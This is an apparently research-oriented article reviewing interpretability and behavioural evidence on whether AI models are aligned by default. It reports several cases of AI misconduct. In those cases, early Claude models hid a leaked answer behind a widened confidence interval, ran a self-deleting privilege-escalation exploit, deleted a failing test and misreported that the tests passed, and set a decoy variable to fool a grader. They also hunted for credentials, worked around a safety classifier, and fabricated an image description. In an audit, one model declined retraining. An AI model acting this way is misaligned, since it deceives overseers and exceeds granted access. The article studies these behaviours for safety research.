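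Anthropic suppressed directions in Mythos 5 that represent being graded, using coding training environments with a high risk of grader exploitation. The model became less likely to flag minor decisions as judgment calls, advertise its own good conduct or announce that it had followed instructions. Its reward for behavior also fell. The effects seemed to be mainly on how it presented its work rather than on its solutions, and Anthropic saw no egregious increase in misaligned tendencies. Mythos 5 therefore seems to tailor its writing partly to its grader, at least in training, but these tests found little sign that it also chooses its actions to suit the grader.

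### Newer models and real use

Mowshowitz predicted that future Opus models would distinguish tests from deployment better but say so less often. Later Claude models fit the first half of this prediction better than the second. Anthropic reports that Claude Sonnet 5 voiced suspicion of being tested significantly more than earlier models, and that its internal representations appear largely able to distinguish evaluations from real use, with modest effects on behavior so far. According to Help Net Security's *Claude Mythos 5.2 arrives with stronger bug hunting and less sandbox-breaking behavior* (2026), Fable 5.2 and Mythos 5.2, which Anthropic released in November, voiced suspicion more often than any other recent Claude model. Anthropic says this makes their behavior in real settings harder to predict. Its *Risk Report* (2026), published in August, had already listed as a limitation of its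 risk assessment that evaluation awareness may be more common than the company believes.

Models' behavior after release provides evidence that doesn't depend on reading or suppressing anything inside them. In the Mythos 5 card, Anthropic argues that its deployed models have behaved broadly as its tests led it to expect. This counts against the idea that the models behave well only during testing, although ordinary use offers few of the high-stakes opportunities that the audits simulate. Early versions of Mythos Preview were a partial exception, because during internal use they took reckless actions whose severity the audits had not made clear. Anthropic's explanation is that the audits struggled to reproduce long sessions on networked computers, so a test can mislead developers even when the model doesn't recognize it as a test.

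## Concealment features during real misbehavior

Early versions of Claude Mythos Preview sometimes broke rules while working on users' tasks, and in a few cases they also hid what they had done. Researchers did not create this behavior on purpose, as they do with the flaws in model organisms. Because these were Anthropic's own models, its researchers could go back to the transcripts and read the activations at the moments when the models hid their actions.

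Anthropic reports a few dozen significant incidents during internal use, nearly all with early versions. In most, the model pushed too hard to finish a task, for example by searching for login credentials that nobody had given it. Cover-ups were much rarer, occurring in under 0.001% of interactions. Automated monitoring found clear cover-ups in fewer than one in a million sessions with Claude Code, Anthropic's coding tool, and none with the final version. The rate could be higher in work that gives a model more obvious reasons to hide something.

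The researchers analyzed these episodes with a sparse autoencoder, trained on a layer about two thirds of the way through the model, and with the verbalizer half of an NLA. They found features for concealment, strategic manipulation and avoiding suspicion, and concluded that the early versions were "aware their actions were deceptive", even where the written text left this unclear. Some episodes support that conclusion more strongly than others.

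### Two cover-ups and a workaround

In one session, the model's instructions barred it from reading certain database records, which contained the answer to its task. While debugging something else, it wrote a search query that was too broad, and the answer appeared in the results. No concerning feature was active when it wrote the query, which suggests that the exposure was accidental. Once the answer appeared, features for cheating and for having privileged information became strongly active, as did one the researchers labeled "point of no return".

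The model didn't disclose the leak. It submitted the leaked figure and widened the confidence interval around it, writing in its reasoning that the interval should look "tight but not implausibly tight". Features for avoiding suspicion and for strategic manipulation were active at that point, and one of the verbalizer's descriptions was "I need to avoid looking like I knew the ground truth". The written reasoning agrees with the internal readings, and someone who read only the reasoning would have caught the model. Elsewhere in the system card, Anthropic says the model tried to solve the problem independently after the leak, but both accounts include its effort to avoid looking too accurate.

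Anthropic's suggestion that the model regarded its explanation in this session as partly an excuse has weaker support. Features for rationalizing theft and for "just following orders" were active when the model reasoned that its actions had been unintentional. But the original query does seem to have been an accident, and a feature that activates on excuses would probably activate on honest ones too.

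In another session, the model needed to edit files it lacked permission to edit. After a long search, it found a way to put code into a configuration file that would run with privileges it wasn't supposed to have. The model called the method "sneaky" in its written plan, and features for backdoors and malware were active. It then designed the exploit to remove itself after running. In a code comment, it gave an innocent reason for this, to keep later comparisons between file versions clean. As the model ran the cleanup commands, strategic-manipulation features were active, and the verbalizer's output included the phrase "cleanup to avoid detection". The comment and the internal readings point to different reasons for the cleanup, and the action alone doesn't show which is right.

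A third session shows that similar features can mean different things. A safety classifier stopped the model from writing a script that would skip permission checks. The model acknowledged that the block was correct, then planned to leave out the forbidden setting and let the user add it when launching the script. Features for evasion, secrecy and policy violations were active as it wrote this plan, although the text mentioned none of them. However, the verbalizer described the plan as legitimate and "the right call". Anthropic concludes that the features tracked the act of getting around a check, not a belief that doing so was wrong. The classifier also blocked the workaround, and the model then wrote a clean script.

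### Silent reasoning about a grader

Two further episodes come from training, where a grader scores the model's work. In the first, the model had to complete a task without macros, Python or scripts. It used macros anyway and set an unused variable, No_macro_used=True, at the top of its script. The verbalizer's output described the line as a "trick to obscure intent from code-checking heuristics" and mentioned what the grader was likely to check. The model's written text contained no reasoning about a grader.

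In the second case, the model had to make five failing tests pass without modifying any test files. Its fix broke another test that had been passing, and the model deleted that test's file instead of repairing the fix. To justify this, it wrote that a deletion doesn't count as a modification and that the test was out of date anyway. It then reported that all five tests passed and did not mention the deletion. The instructions had said that most of the reward depended on those five tests, so the model did not have to guess that it would be graded. It wrote nothing about being caught, but just after the deletion the verbalizer described concern that the grader would penalize it. The verbalizer's descriptions mentioned grading on about 10% of the tokens in the transcript.

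The two tools gave different results for this episode. The autoencoder showed a feature for knowingly breaking rules as the model deleted the file, but no feature for awareness of a grader. Anthropic trusts the verbalizer here because its output mentions grading across so many tokens, and suspects that the autoencoder was too small to have learned the relevant feature. If so, an auditor with only the autoencoder would have seen signs that the model knew it was breaking rules, but not that it was trying to satisfy a grader.

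The researchers did not test whether this silent reasoning caused either action. The closest test is the odd-and-even experiment on Opus 4.6, in which changing "reward" to "penalty" in the NLA's descriptions moved the model back toward the odd numbers that users had asked for. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues made this edit at the closing bracket of the line of code that defined the reward, because the activation there represented the reward strongly. They then passed both versions of the description through the reconstructor:

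Δ = reconstructor(edited description) − reconstructor(original description)

They averaged Δ over five descriptions of the same token and added a multiple of the average to the model's activation at that token. The steered model still answered with a number every time.

In Fraser-Taliente and colleagues' experiment with a rhyme, the edited description contained the word "mouse", so the added vector might simply have made that word more likely. The reward edit contains no number for the model to repeat, so it more plausibly changed the model's representation of the reward, which then changed its choice of number. They also found that a larger reward in the instructions made even answers more common, as one would expect if the model was responding to the reward. The result is causal evidence about an unstated representation of a grader, but the behavior was too sensitive to small changes in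 the prompt to show how models act in training.

### What happens when researchers turn the features up

In GPT-4o, turning up the toxic persona feature made the model behave worse. Anthropic found that turning up features tied to rule-breaking in Mythos Preview often had the opposite effect. In the clearest example, a user asked the model to fix a bug and submit a signed change, but the model said it lacked the credentials to sign it. The user replied, "But you did it before!" The model then searched the computer for credentials and finally tried to extract them from the memory of a running program. A feature for unsafe and risky code was active on and off throughout the session and peaked when the model proposed reading that memory.

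When the researchers reran the session with this feature turned down, the model stopped searching for credentials. It pursued the task by ordinary means, apparently without considering the risky route. When they turned the feature up, the model also searched less, but because it called the task unsafe and declined to continue. In some other sessions, turning the feature up moderately increased the misbehavior, and the model mostly refused only at higher strengths.

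Anthropic suggests this happens because the feature represents both the risky action and a sense that the action is bad. Weak activation would bring up the idea of the action, and strong activation would trigger a refusal. The ten emotion directions most similar to the feature support this, since all were for unpleasant emotions, including "disgusted" and "enraged", but even the closest had a cosine similarity of only 0.13.

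If this explanation is right, an active feature for wrongdoing is a poor predictor of what the model will do next. The feature may be active both when a model is about to refuse a dangerous request and when it is about to comply, perhaps more strongly before a refusal.

Haste seems to explain the model's destructive actions better than hostility does. In another experiment, the researchers cut real sessions off just before the model did something hard to reverse, such as deleting files that the user hadn't asked it to delete, and had the model continue from there many times. Adding directions for feeling peaceful or relaxed made the model deliberate less and act destructively more often. Directions for frustration or paranoia had the opposite effect, as did those for cautious or analytical characters. Even without steering, the directions for pleasant emotions were more active before destructive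 actions than before comparable moments when the model stopped to think.

Anthropic used a similar method to test whether post-training had taught the model to misbehave. Its researchers cut flagged transcripts off just before the misconduct and had both the pretrained network and the final model continue them. The final model cheated on tasks and took overeager actions considerably more often, but concealment and destructive actions were modestly less common. The comparison may make the pretrained network look worse than it is, because the transcripts it continued were already heading toward misconduct. In some cases the researchers traced a behavior to training examples that had rewarded something very similar. Post-training therefore seems to have made the model more likely to take shortcuts, but not more likely to hide them.

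### Mythos 5 and knowing transgression

In the card for Claude Mythos 5, published two months later, Anthropic reports more broadly that the model still sometimes takes reckless or destructive actions to achieve a user's goals, and that it is "aware that these actions are transgressive while it engages in them".

During most of this model's post-training, probes scanned every training transcript for signs of dishonesty, reward hacking (earning a high score without doing the task as intended) and various emotions. A Claude-based investigator then examined the flagged transcripts with an NLA. The table gives four of the cases it found.

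| What Mythos 5 did | What its text conveyed | What the NLA described |
|---|---|---|
| Broke a web address into pieces after a filter rejected it, although its instructions forbade direct internet access | It was checking whether the network was reachable | A trick to get around the filter |
| Described an image in detail when it had received only a placeholder | It could see the image | Fabrication |
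| Used a finished reference solution that it found in a project's history | It had made ordinary engineering choices | A justification that had to look like good practice |
| Ended an exhaustive search of a knowledge base after one query | No relevant papers existed | A token budget that was almost gone, although 2.43 million tokens remained |

In the first two cases, the model's text was misleading and the NLA described the deception. The third is less clear because nothing in the task forbade using the reference solution, and the model recognized in its chain of thought that the task was graded and acknowledged the reference. It left this out of its final report to the user. In the last case, the model didn't state its reason but did not misbehave, because the reason was apparently a mistake about how much room it had left.

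Elsewhere in the same card, Anthropic warns that NLA descriptions can be invented. By themselves, they show that the model associates its situation with certain concepts, not that it is reasoning about them or acting on them, so they don't justify the word "aware". The investigator was also instructed to look for places where the internal representations and the stated reasoning disagreed. Because some NLA descriptions are invented, this search will produce some disagreements that aren't real.

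The labels on probes and features need similar caution, because they are researchers' guesses about what a pattern of activity represents. A probe for "feeling bored" flagged the reference-solution case, leading researchers to a real problem that had no obvious connection to boredom.

### Agreement in bad conduct, uncertainty about good conduct

The simplest reading of these episodes is that the models' internal states agreed with their conduct but not with what they told their users. The models broke rules, and their activations represented rule-breaking. This is useful to a developer because existing tools could find traces of the problem. It also fits the prediction by Marks and colleagues that a model's bad traits would resemble familiar human ones, since cheating, secrecy and making excuses are all common in human writing.

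On this reading, the episodes are also direct evidence against the strongest form of the default-alignment claim, that models are "genuinely trying to do what they're supposed to do". A model that represented the rule, broke it and then disguised the result was not trying to follow it, at least during that session, whereas a model that misunderstood the rule could have been. Such sessions are rare, which limits how much they reveal about the model's usual behavior.

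The researchers mostly looked inside the model because its conduct had already attracted attention. These cases therefore show which internal states accompanied bad conduct, but not how often the same states accompany conduct that looks fine.

In one training episode, a bug had left Mythos Preview without the tool for deleting files, so it emptied them instead. This was a valid solution, but a feature labeled "guilt and shame over moral wrongdoing" was active while the model considered it. Anthropic worries that rewarding such episodes could teach a model to override what it represents as wrong, and that the model might then do so elsewhere, much as narrow training on insecure code can produce broad misbehavior.

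A more troubling example comes from an audit of Mythos 5, in which the auditor staged a ritual to lead the model through "releasing" its safety dispositions, then asked whether it would consent to retraining that would prevent this in future. The model calmly declined and wrote that it would not sabotage anything or deceive its evaluators. On the same tokens, the NLA described a model "weighing sabotage" and treating the company as an adversary. Anthropic notes that the conversation was about the model's autonomy and its objections to retraining, so the NLA could have produced these descriptions even if the model had not adopted that attitude. Anthropic still takes them as a sign of some gap between the model's internal and outward reactions. Even if the descriptions are accurate, they could mean that the model considered sabotage and decided against it.

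To find out how common such states are, researchers would have to measure them on ordinary work. The training monitor for Mythos Preview shows why this is difficult. It flagged a transcript when a feature's peak activity was in the top 1% of a comparison set. As with deception probes, false alarms would far outnumber real cases if cover-ups were rare. If they occurred in one transcript in a million, a feature that caught them all and also flagged 1% of other transcripts would raise about 10,000 false alarms for each real case. Anthropic discarded groups of flagged transcripts in which the model was only reading about a concept or writing fiction, then reviewed the most worrying groups by hand. That procedure is well suited to finding misconduct, but it doesn't count the harmless-looking transcripts in which the model was hiding something.

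Neither card reports a coherent misaligned goal behind the incidents. Anthropic is fairly confident that they were attempts to complete users' tasks by unwanted means, and its monitoring of internal use found no long-term strategic deception. The timing of the features in the leaked-answer session supports this view. In the model organism with a planted objective, features for that objective were active at the start of almost every reply, whereas in the leaked-answer session no suspicious features were active until the answer appeared. But this is one session, and the autoencoder could lack a feature for a lasting aim, just as an autoencoder had no feature for a grader in the deleted-test episode.

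## A test of whether interpretability tools add to reading the transcript

Anthropic's researchers found traces of concealment in Mythos Preview's activations, but they were mostly examining transcripts that already looked suspicious. To measure what activation readings add, researchers must compare them with what a careful reader learns from the text alone, on questions with checkable answers. Karvonen, Ong and colleagues (2026) made that comparison in *Would this change your answer?* Most of them work at Anthropic, which uses the same kinds of tools to assess its own models.

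The test is whether an explanation helps predict what a model will do when its input changes. For example, if a model recommended a restaurant because the user mentioned a toddler, it should recommend a different one when the message no longer mentions the toddler. This applies the predictive grade of evidence to the causes of single behaviors.

### Finding odd behaviors and testing their causes

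They call their automated pipeline CHIVE, for Counterfactual Hypothesis Investigation Via Edits. It has four steps.

1. The model under study answers thousands of prompts, 30 times each. Most prompts come from WildChat, a collection of real conversations with chatbots.
2. Claude Opus 4.6 reads the answers and picks out an unexpected behavior that occurs in at least 30% of them. It also writes a yes-or-no question for detecting that behavior, which stays fixed from then on.
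3. An agent edits the prompt in 10 to 15 ways to test possible causes. After each edit the model answers 30 more times, and a separate model uses the fixed question to count how often the behavior occurs.
4. A judge scores how well the experiments support the agent's explanation, and the researchers discard weakly supported ones.

The agent's explanation may still be partly wrong, so Karvonen and colleagues rely only on the measured effect of each edit. They count an edit as changing the behavior if it moves the rate by at least 50 percentage points, and as having no effect if it moves the rate by at most 15. They drop edits that fall in between. The wide gap is sensible because, with 30 answers for each rate, the difference between two rates has a standard error of up to 13 points.

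In one investigation, a user had asked Google's Gemma 3 27B to explain a script containing the function randomNum(max, min). The function multiplies a random fraction by max, rounds down and adds min. For randomNum(10, 2), the first two steps give a whole number from 0 to 9, so the function returns 2 to 11. Gemma traced the steps correctly but then gave the range as 2 to 9 in 26 of 30 answers (87%). The table shows the thresholds applied to some of the agent's edits.

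| Edit to the prompt | Answers with the mistake | Effect under the thresholds |
|---|---|---|
| Rename max and min to a and b | 3% | Changes the behavior |
| Rename them to range and offset | 20% | Changes the behavior |
| Ask for bugs in the function | 43% | In between, dropped |
| Rename them to upper and lower | 57% | In between, dropped |
| Add a comment explaining what max and min do | 73% | No effect |
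| Show the function without the rest of the script | 93% | No effect |

Gemma apparently took the range from the parameters' names and did not use its own arithmetic. The researchers take at most two true claims and two false ones from each investigation, all in the form "this edit would change the behavior". The false claims are hard to dismiss because the agent had selected each of those edits as promising enough to try.

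### Predictions with and without the tools

The researchers removed claims that had vague mechanisms or failed to reproduce, and edits that changed several things at once. For Gemma, this left 1,294 of 4,433 claims, about half of them true. A predictor, usually Claude Opus 4.8, then read the original transcript and a claim, and estimated the probability that the claim was true.

Other predictors could also make up to five calls to a tool that reads Gemma's activations. An activation oracle answers a question about a chosen stretch of the transcript. An NLA describes the activation at up to 32 tokens per call, and a sparse autoencoder lists the 15 most active features at each of those tokens. The predictors could not edit the prompt or steer the model, since that would mean running the experiment.

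The table gives the AUROC for each predictor. No tool improved on the transcript alone.

| Predictor | Transcript only | With activation oracle | With NLA | With sparse autoencoder |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 0.814 | 0.810 | 0.808 | 0.812 |
| GPT-5.5 | 0.819 | 0.810 | 0.812 | 0.809 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 0.793 | 0.784 | 0.654 | 0.746 |

The small differences for Opus are within the noise, while the NLA and the sparse autoencoder clearly lowered Gemini's score. The baseline of about 0.81 could in principle be improved, but nobody knows by how much, because some effects may be impossible to predict without running the edit.

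Karvonen and colleagues tried to overturn the result in several ways. When they allowed 2, 5 or 10 tool calls and 16, 32 or 64 tokens per call, the change in AUROC ranged from −0.012 to +0.004, and every confidence interval included zero. On short transcripts, they gave the predictor the NLA's description of every token. They rewrote the prompts by hand, then had Claude Fable 5 spend a night optimizing prompts and settings for each tool. They also restored the claims they had filtered out, and repeated the test on Qwen3 8B with and without a written chain of thought. No tool helped in any of these tests.

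### Why the readings did not help

The tools did change the predictors' answers, sometimes for the better. In a summary on Anthropic's blog, Karvonen and colleagues report that on the randomNum mistake, the NLA described Gemma as "likely generating a random integer between min and max", which is the mistaken interpretation. A predictor that sees this description can infer that Gemma is interpreting the function from its names, and that neutral names should remove the error. But the description doesn't show that the names cause the error. It would fit equally well if the rest of the script had suggested the wrong range, and only the edit that removed the script rules this out.

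In another case, Gemma recommended MiniLM as the best small model for a chatbot, although MiniLM can't generate text. The proposed edit added a requirement that the chatbot answer in natural language. The NLA's descriptions didn't distinguish models that generate text from models that don't, so the predictor correctly lowered its probability that the edit would matter from 0.50 to 0.25.

The opposite happened with a request about the goals that streamers set on Twitch. The user named no channel, but Gemma looked up one called "xqc". Gemma had copied the name from the prompt, where it appeared only as a default setting of an unrelated tool. The NLA's descriptions mentioned famous streamers, and xQc is one, so the predictor lowered its probability that changing the default would matter from 0.56 to 0.32. But changing the default eliminated the behavior.

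The descriptions usually covered both the part of the prompt that mattered and the behavior, but almost never linked the two. Among 479 claims where the edit changed the behavior, a judge model found an explicit statement of the cause for only three (0.6%). Applying the judge to every token of the transcripts raised the share to 1.2%.

Vaguer hints were common but weak evidence. The judge found at least one in 47% of true claims and 30% of false ones. By Bayes' rule, if half of all claims are true, a hint raises the probability that a claim is true from 50% to 61%, and the absence of one lowers it to 43%. Most of this information was already in the transcript, since adding the hints to the transcript-only predictions changed the AUROC by 0.001.

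When a tool changed a prediction, the change was usually toward "no effect". With the NLA, Opus became less accurate on true claims (from 73% to 63%) and more accurate on false ones (from 74% to 81%), so the changes roughly canceled. One likely reason is that the predictor treats a tool's failure to report a cause as evidence that there is none. If a tool missed a motive in an audit, the same habit would lead the auditor to conclude that the motive was absent.

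These tools had helped in auditing games, where researchers planted a flaw in the model by narrow fine-tuning. A planted flaw tends to appear in the activations as a concept found nowhere in the prompt, such as reward models in a conversation about soup. The cause of ordinary behavior is usually already in the prompt, so a tool that identifies it gives the predictor no new information. The researchers leave open whether present tools fail to extract the causal link from activations or whether activations lack it, in which case tools would have to examine weights or circuits.

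A reader of the forum version, *Evaluating Explanations of LLM Behavior In The Wild with Counterfactual Experiments*, suggested that many of these behaviors come from correlations in the training data and involve little processing for a tool to detect. In one example, Qwen3 8B had to choose two shows from a list of 14 and write a story about them. It chose *Phineas and Ferb* in all 30 answers when that show came first, and in 4 of 30 when it came last. In its chain of thought, the model attributed the choice to the show's popularity. It may just have learned that lists of shows tend to begin with the best one.

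Defenders of these tools often argue that they are useful for suggesting hypotheses that researchers can test by other means. Karvonen and colleagues tested this on four cases where Fraser-Taliente and colleagues had used an NLA to explain a behavior. They described each behavior without its cause to Opus 4.1 and Opus 4.5, whose training ended before the NLA paper appeared, and asked for five guesses at the cause. For each model and each case, the NLA's explanation was among the first three guesses in at least 60% of attempts. In the case where Opus 4.6 reported a sum as 491 although its tool had returned 492, the NLA's explanation was the first guess every time. The test covered only four cases and did not examine using an NLA to scan many transcripts for problems nobody has noticed.

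To test whether a model has better access to the causes of its own behavior than outside tools do, Karvonen and colleagues trained Qwen3 8B and Llama 3.1 8B on the same data to predict how prompt edits would change Qwen's behavior. They then did the same for Llama's behavior. The model predicting its own behavior did no better than the other model in either case. All four trained predictors came close to or matched Opus 4.8, which had only read the transcripts.

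### What carries over to real audits

Karvonen and colleagues warn against applying the result directly to Anthropic's system cards. Most of the behaviors CHIVE found are simple, such as a coding mistake or an odd choice in a story. Writing code to fool a grader is more sophisticated, and a model might represent it more distinctly. The cards also often include claims about a model's beliefs, such as that it knew its cleanup code hid misconduct. Detecting such a state can be useful even if it didn't cause the behavior.

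But claims about what a model believes often suggest that the belief affects its behavior. When Mythos Preview planned a way around a permission check, the NLA described the plan as legitimate. This is reassuring only if the model would have stopped had it seen the plan as illegitimate, which the NLA's description does not show. Karvonen and colleagues recommend treating causal claims from these tools as suggestive evidence until an intervention confirms them. They also want system cards to distinguish findings that only the tools revealed from those a reader could get from the transcript. In the leaked-answer session, for instance, the model's written reasoning already revealed the cover-up.

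In a comment under the forum version, Samuel Marks, a coauthor of the study, calls the evaluation a fair test and says it lowered his confidence in the tools. But he doesn't consider it the best case for interpretability, because every behavior in it depends on some part of the prompt that researchers can edit. He expects the tools to matter more where that is impossible, as when a model refrains from serious harm because it silently suspects a test. Researchers can't easily vary the realism of a scene in which a model has the chance to kill someone. His other example is an answer with a flaw that the model recognizes but that is too subtle for people to notice.

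### Evidence that can convince others

Marks's examples are the cases where behavior supplies the least evidence. Ryan Greenblatt of the AI safety organization Redwood Research argues that internal evidence alone won't fill that gap. In his post *To be legible, evidence of misalignment probably has to be behavioral*, he asks what would persuade decision-makers to take an expensive step such as withdrawing a model. Suppose a tool trained to report a model's honest predictions indicates that an action would have terrible consequences and is unlikely to be an accident, but no human can see how it would cause harm. Greenblatt doubts this would trigger a strong response, even if excellent theory and experiments supported the tool. He thinks the evidence has to rest at least partly on behavior that many people can understand. In the discussion of the post, he agreed that he mainly means an actually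 dangerous action, not just alarming text.

The argument is about persuasion, so it doesn't show that internal evidence is uninformative. Greenblatt himself lists uses for such evidence. A company's staff could handle a suspicious model more cautiously, or use a detector to test ways of removing the misalignment. Internal evidence could also support one interpretation of a harmful act over another.

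The best reply is that interpretability can help produce the behavioral evidence. For example, suppressing evaluation awareness in Claude Sonnet 4.5 made its alignment tests usable again, according to *Our Pivot To Pragmatic Interpretability*, a talk published by FAR.AI. Greenblatt accepts this use of interpretability but warns that enough optimization might make any model look misaligned.

Another reply, from a commenter on *To be legible, evidence of misalignment probably has to be behavioral*, compares internal readings to EEG recordings of the brain. Doctors sometimes treat a patient based on an EEG pattern before symptoms appear, because the pattern has predicted illness before. People could come to trust a deception probe in the same way by testing it on models whose misconduct they can still recognize. This reply is convincing, but it supports much of Greenblatt's point, because the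 probe's record would consist of correct predictions about behavior. CHIVE is an attempt to measure such a record for three tools, and they added nothing beyond the transcript.

### Beliefs and the contexts that reveal them

Friedman and Duede (2026) make a philosophical version of the argument in *Interpretability (Propositional and Mechanistic) Needs Behavior*. They criticize the practice of finding an internal state that plays the role of a belief and concluding that the model has that belief. Such a state is usually required to be accurate, fit with other such states, occur across many topics and guide output.

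Friedman and Duede object that a state could meet these criteria without being a belief. Philosophers distinguish believing a claim from accepting it, or treating it as settled for some practical purpose. During a trial, a lawyer may accept that a client is innocent without believing it. Like belief, acceptance guides action and must be fairly consistent. But acceptance varies with the practical stakes, while belief responds to evidence and stays the same across contexts. To tell them apart, an observer has to vary the stakes and the evidence and see how the state responds. Friedman and Duede think current probes are too coarse for this, since a probe shows only whether activations correlate with a label.

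Friedman and Duede draw a parallel with neuroscience. Weakly electric fish adjust their electric fields when they meet, to avoid interfering with each other. Researchers had studied this response with signals that covered the whole fish. They learned only by watching fish hunt that such broad signals mostly serve communication, while prey produce narrow ones. Experiments with narrow signals then revealed a filtering mechanism that the earlier work had missed. Friedman and Duede conclude that behavior should supply the hypotheses before anyone looks inside a model. They do not dismiss interpretability, but they deny that it is the largest part of the explanation.

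For language models, they propose varying the prompt, the available tools, the training and the conversation so far. They cite experiments in which models changed both their stated views and their choices after reading or debating at length, so a measurement taken at the start of a conversation may not hold at the end. They also ask for severe tests, which a hypothesis would almost certainly fail if it were false. CHIVE does much of what they propose, because its edits change the context, and each could have refuted the agent's explanation.

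Friedman and Duede raise the problem of evaluation awareness but do not resolve it. A test of good conduct is not severe if the model recognizes that it is being tested. *Principles for picking practical interpretability projects* accordingly recommends using interpretability on problems that behavioral oversight is inherently unable to handle. To trust a tool's readings on such problems, researchers would first need to see it predict correctly where they can check the answer. In CHIVE's 1,294 checkable cases for Gemma, the tool did no better than a careful reader.

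## How optimists and pessimists read the evidence

The table compares ten cases that bear on the claim of alignment by default, the last of which is Karvonen and colleagues' test of interpretability tools. A planted flaw is one that researchers trained into a model, a staged flaw is one they prompted, and a natural flaw arose without either. The third column gives the strongest grade of evidence in each case. The last two columns cover whether a model's internal state agrees with its words and whether the model has an aim other than the one it shows, which are the two questions from the first section.

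| Case | Flaw | Strongest evidence | Internal state against words | Another aim |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Toxic persona feature in GPT-4o | Planted, through bad training answers | Causal, partly predictive | Not tested; the malice was open | Feature barely active in the ordinary model |
| Trait directions | Natural and planted | Causal; predictive for the effects of fine-tuning | Not tested | Unwanted characters persist, with no sign that they drive ordinary replies |
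| Sycophancy | Natural | Causal | Partial mismatch: some models carry a signal that the user is wrong | No strategic flattery found |
| Deception probes | Mostly staged | Predictive between staged tests | Mismatch, usually on instruction | Not tested |
| Denied goals | Planted, plus natural censorship | Predictive for most planted goals | Mismatch | Active goals found, inactive goal missed |
| Audit for a planted objective | Planted | Decoded, later causal | Mismatch | Yes; three of four teams found it |
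| Circuit tracing | Mostly natural | Causal | Mismatch in explanations of arithmetic | Only where planted |
| Evaluation awareness | Natural | Causal, but barely stronger than controls in one model | Mismatch: unspoken suspicion | Suppressing the suspicion released little power-seeking |
| Concealment in Mythos models | Natural | Mostly decoded | Mismatch with what users were told | No coherent goal found |
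| Test of interpretability tools | Natural | Predictive, but no better than the transcript | Not tested | Not tested |

### Patterns across the cases

Seven of the ten cases contain some mismatch between a model's internal state and its words, but the mismatches are not equally serious. Claude 3.5 Haiku said it added numbers the way schools teach when its circuits worked differently, probably because it could not access those circuits. There is more reason to doubt the honesty of an early version of Mythos Preview, which widened a confidence interval so that nobody would notice it had seen the answer.

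Researchers have found hidden aims only where they were planted. Either current models have no hidden aims except planted ones, or the tools find an aim only when the training text describes it, as it did for the reward-model organism. Only a case that combines a natural flaw, predictive evidence and a test for a hidden aim could decide between these explanations, and the table contains no such case.

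Many of the mismatches favor whoever judges the answer. Llama switched from helium to the user's answer, hydrogen; Haiku worked backward from the number the user had suggested; and Mythos Preview set a variable apparently meant to reassure a grader. A collection of habits that earned good ratings would produce this pattern, and so would a model that pursues reward as its goal. A schemer might do the same things while being scored, but all ten cases can be explained without one.

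Reading a model's text often worked as well as reading its activations. Asking a model whether it had told the truth caught lies about as well as FAR.AI's best probe, and one team found the planted objective by prefilling the model's answers. In two important exceptions, the written reasoning gave no sign of Opus 4.6's suspicion in the blackmail test or of what Mythos Preview represented about its grader.

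The ten cases are also less independent than they look. Four mainly concern Claude models that Anthropic's own researchers examined, and in two of these, on evaluation awareness and concealment, much of the evidence comes from natural language autoencoders. Both cases overstate the gap between the models' internal states and their words if the autoencoders tend to describe motives that aren't there, and understate it if they tend to miss motives.

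### The case for alignment by default

This kind of optimism predates chat assistants. In his 2020 post *Alignment By Default*, which shares its title with Cosmos Institute's essay, John Wentworth asked whether a powerful enough system would learn human values from unlabeled data. He estimated about a 10% chance that ordinary progress in deep learning would lead to aligned AI, a plausible but not very likely outcome.

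By late 2025 the safety researcher Adrià Garriga-Alonso thought alignment was mostly happening. In *Alignment will happen by default. What’s next?*, he argues that the classic theory of risk wrongly predicted that heavy optimization on an imperfect measure of good behavior would teach an AI to value things that people don't. Developers have kept adding reinforcement learning, yet he sees models getting better at following their developers' intent.

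Garriga-Alonso explains the best-known evidence of deception in the same way. It comes from the insider-trading test, on which Apollo Research also tried its probes. In the test, another trader tells the trading bot that everyone is counting on it. Garriga-Alonso thinks the bot infers that the people it works for want the illegal trade and want to be able to deny it. He cites the original study's finding that strongly discouraging the behavior in the system prompt cut its rate to almost 0%, while strongly encouraging it raised the rate to almost 100%. A model with its own reasons to deceive should be harder to stop with a prompt. But a model hiding its reasons would also obey a clear prohibition if it thought someone was checking, so the result fits both views.

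He also cites a 2025 experiment in which Cundy and Gleave rewarded a model for answers that their lie-detection probes classified as honest. Lies fell from 25% to 5%, and the model did not learn to evade the probes even though they were never updated. This is encouraging for using internal readings in training, although it covers one setting in which the researchers could tell what was true.

The internal evidence gives optimists three further arguments. The first is that bad traits can be detected inside a model. Anthropic's pipeline can find a direction in a model's activations for evil or flattery. Brief fine-tuning on secure code also brought a broadly misaligned GPT-4o back to near-perfect alignment scores, which fits Garriga-Alonso's picture of a "basin of alignment" that training easily pulls a model back into. However, finding a trait's direction doesn't guarantee control over the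 trait. When Drake and Eberstadt subtracted such a direction throughout training on bad medical advice, misaligned answers doubled.

The second argument is that models reveal their misbehavior when asked. Garriga-Alonso reports that a model asked whether it is cheating on a task says that it is and that cheating is bad. FAR.AI's results are consistent with this, since self-report ranked lies about planted goals as well as the axial probe did. But a model can score well on this ranking measure without ever admitting to a lie, so the result shows only that information about the lie reaches the output.

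The third argument concerns hidden aims. Anthropic's monitoring of Mythos Preview found no long-term strategic deception, and suppressing the model's recognition that it was being tested barely changed its power-seeking. The strength of this evidence depends on whether the tools would have detected a hidden aim, and nobody has measured that for aims that arose on their own.

Readers challenged the post's account of everyday honesty. One commenter wrote that models lie to him daily. He said ChatGPT had invented quotations from a scanned PDF, then invented more when he demanded real ones. Another replied that this was ordinary hallucination, because a made-up quotation will naturally resemble what the user asked for. A third cited Anthropic's system card for Claude Opus 4.5, in which the model cheated on impossible coding tasks 35% of the time even when the prompt told it to report that a task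 couldn't be done.

The PDF dispute raises the first section's question about internal agreement. If the model represented the file as unreadable while it wrote the quotations, the commenter is right to call them lies. Nobody in the thread could look at ChatGPT's activations. In the closest case anyone has examined, Claude Mythos 5 described an image it had never received, and the autoencoder's description referred to fabrication. That favors the commenter, though it is one episode and one fallible tool. Garriga-Alonso allowed that such hallucinations may be misaligned lies that are hard to remove, and called the example "a bit of an update". He later edited a footnote on the ethics of insider trading to say that his first view had been naive, "perhaps like the rest of the post".

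Some researchers have become more optimistic without accepting the whole thesis. According to *No, alignment isn't solved*, an article in the AI publication Transformer, the safety researcher David Dalrymple finds current models more aligned than he had expected, but the low end of his estimate for existential risk from AI is still 5%.

### The case against

Evan Hubinger of Anthropic agrees with much of the optimists' case. In *Alignment remains a hard, unsolved problem*, he says that if he had to choose between what Claude 3 Opus would want after ideal reflection and what a median human would want, it would be a close call. He is still worried because he thinks developers have so far faced only easy versions of the alignment problem.

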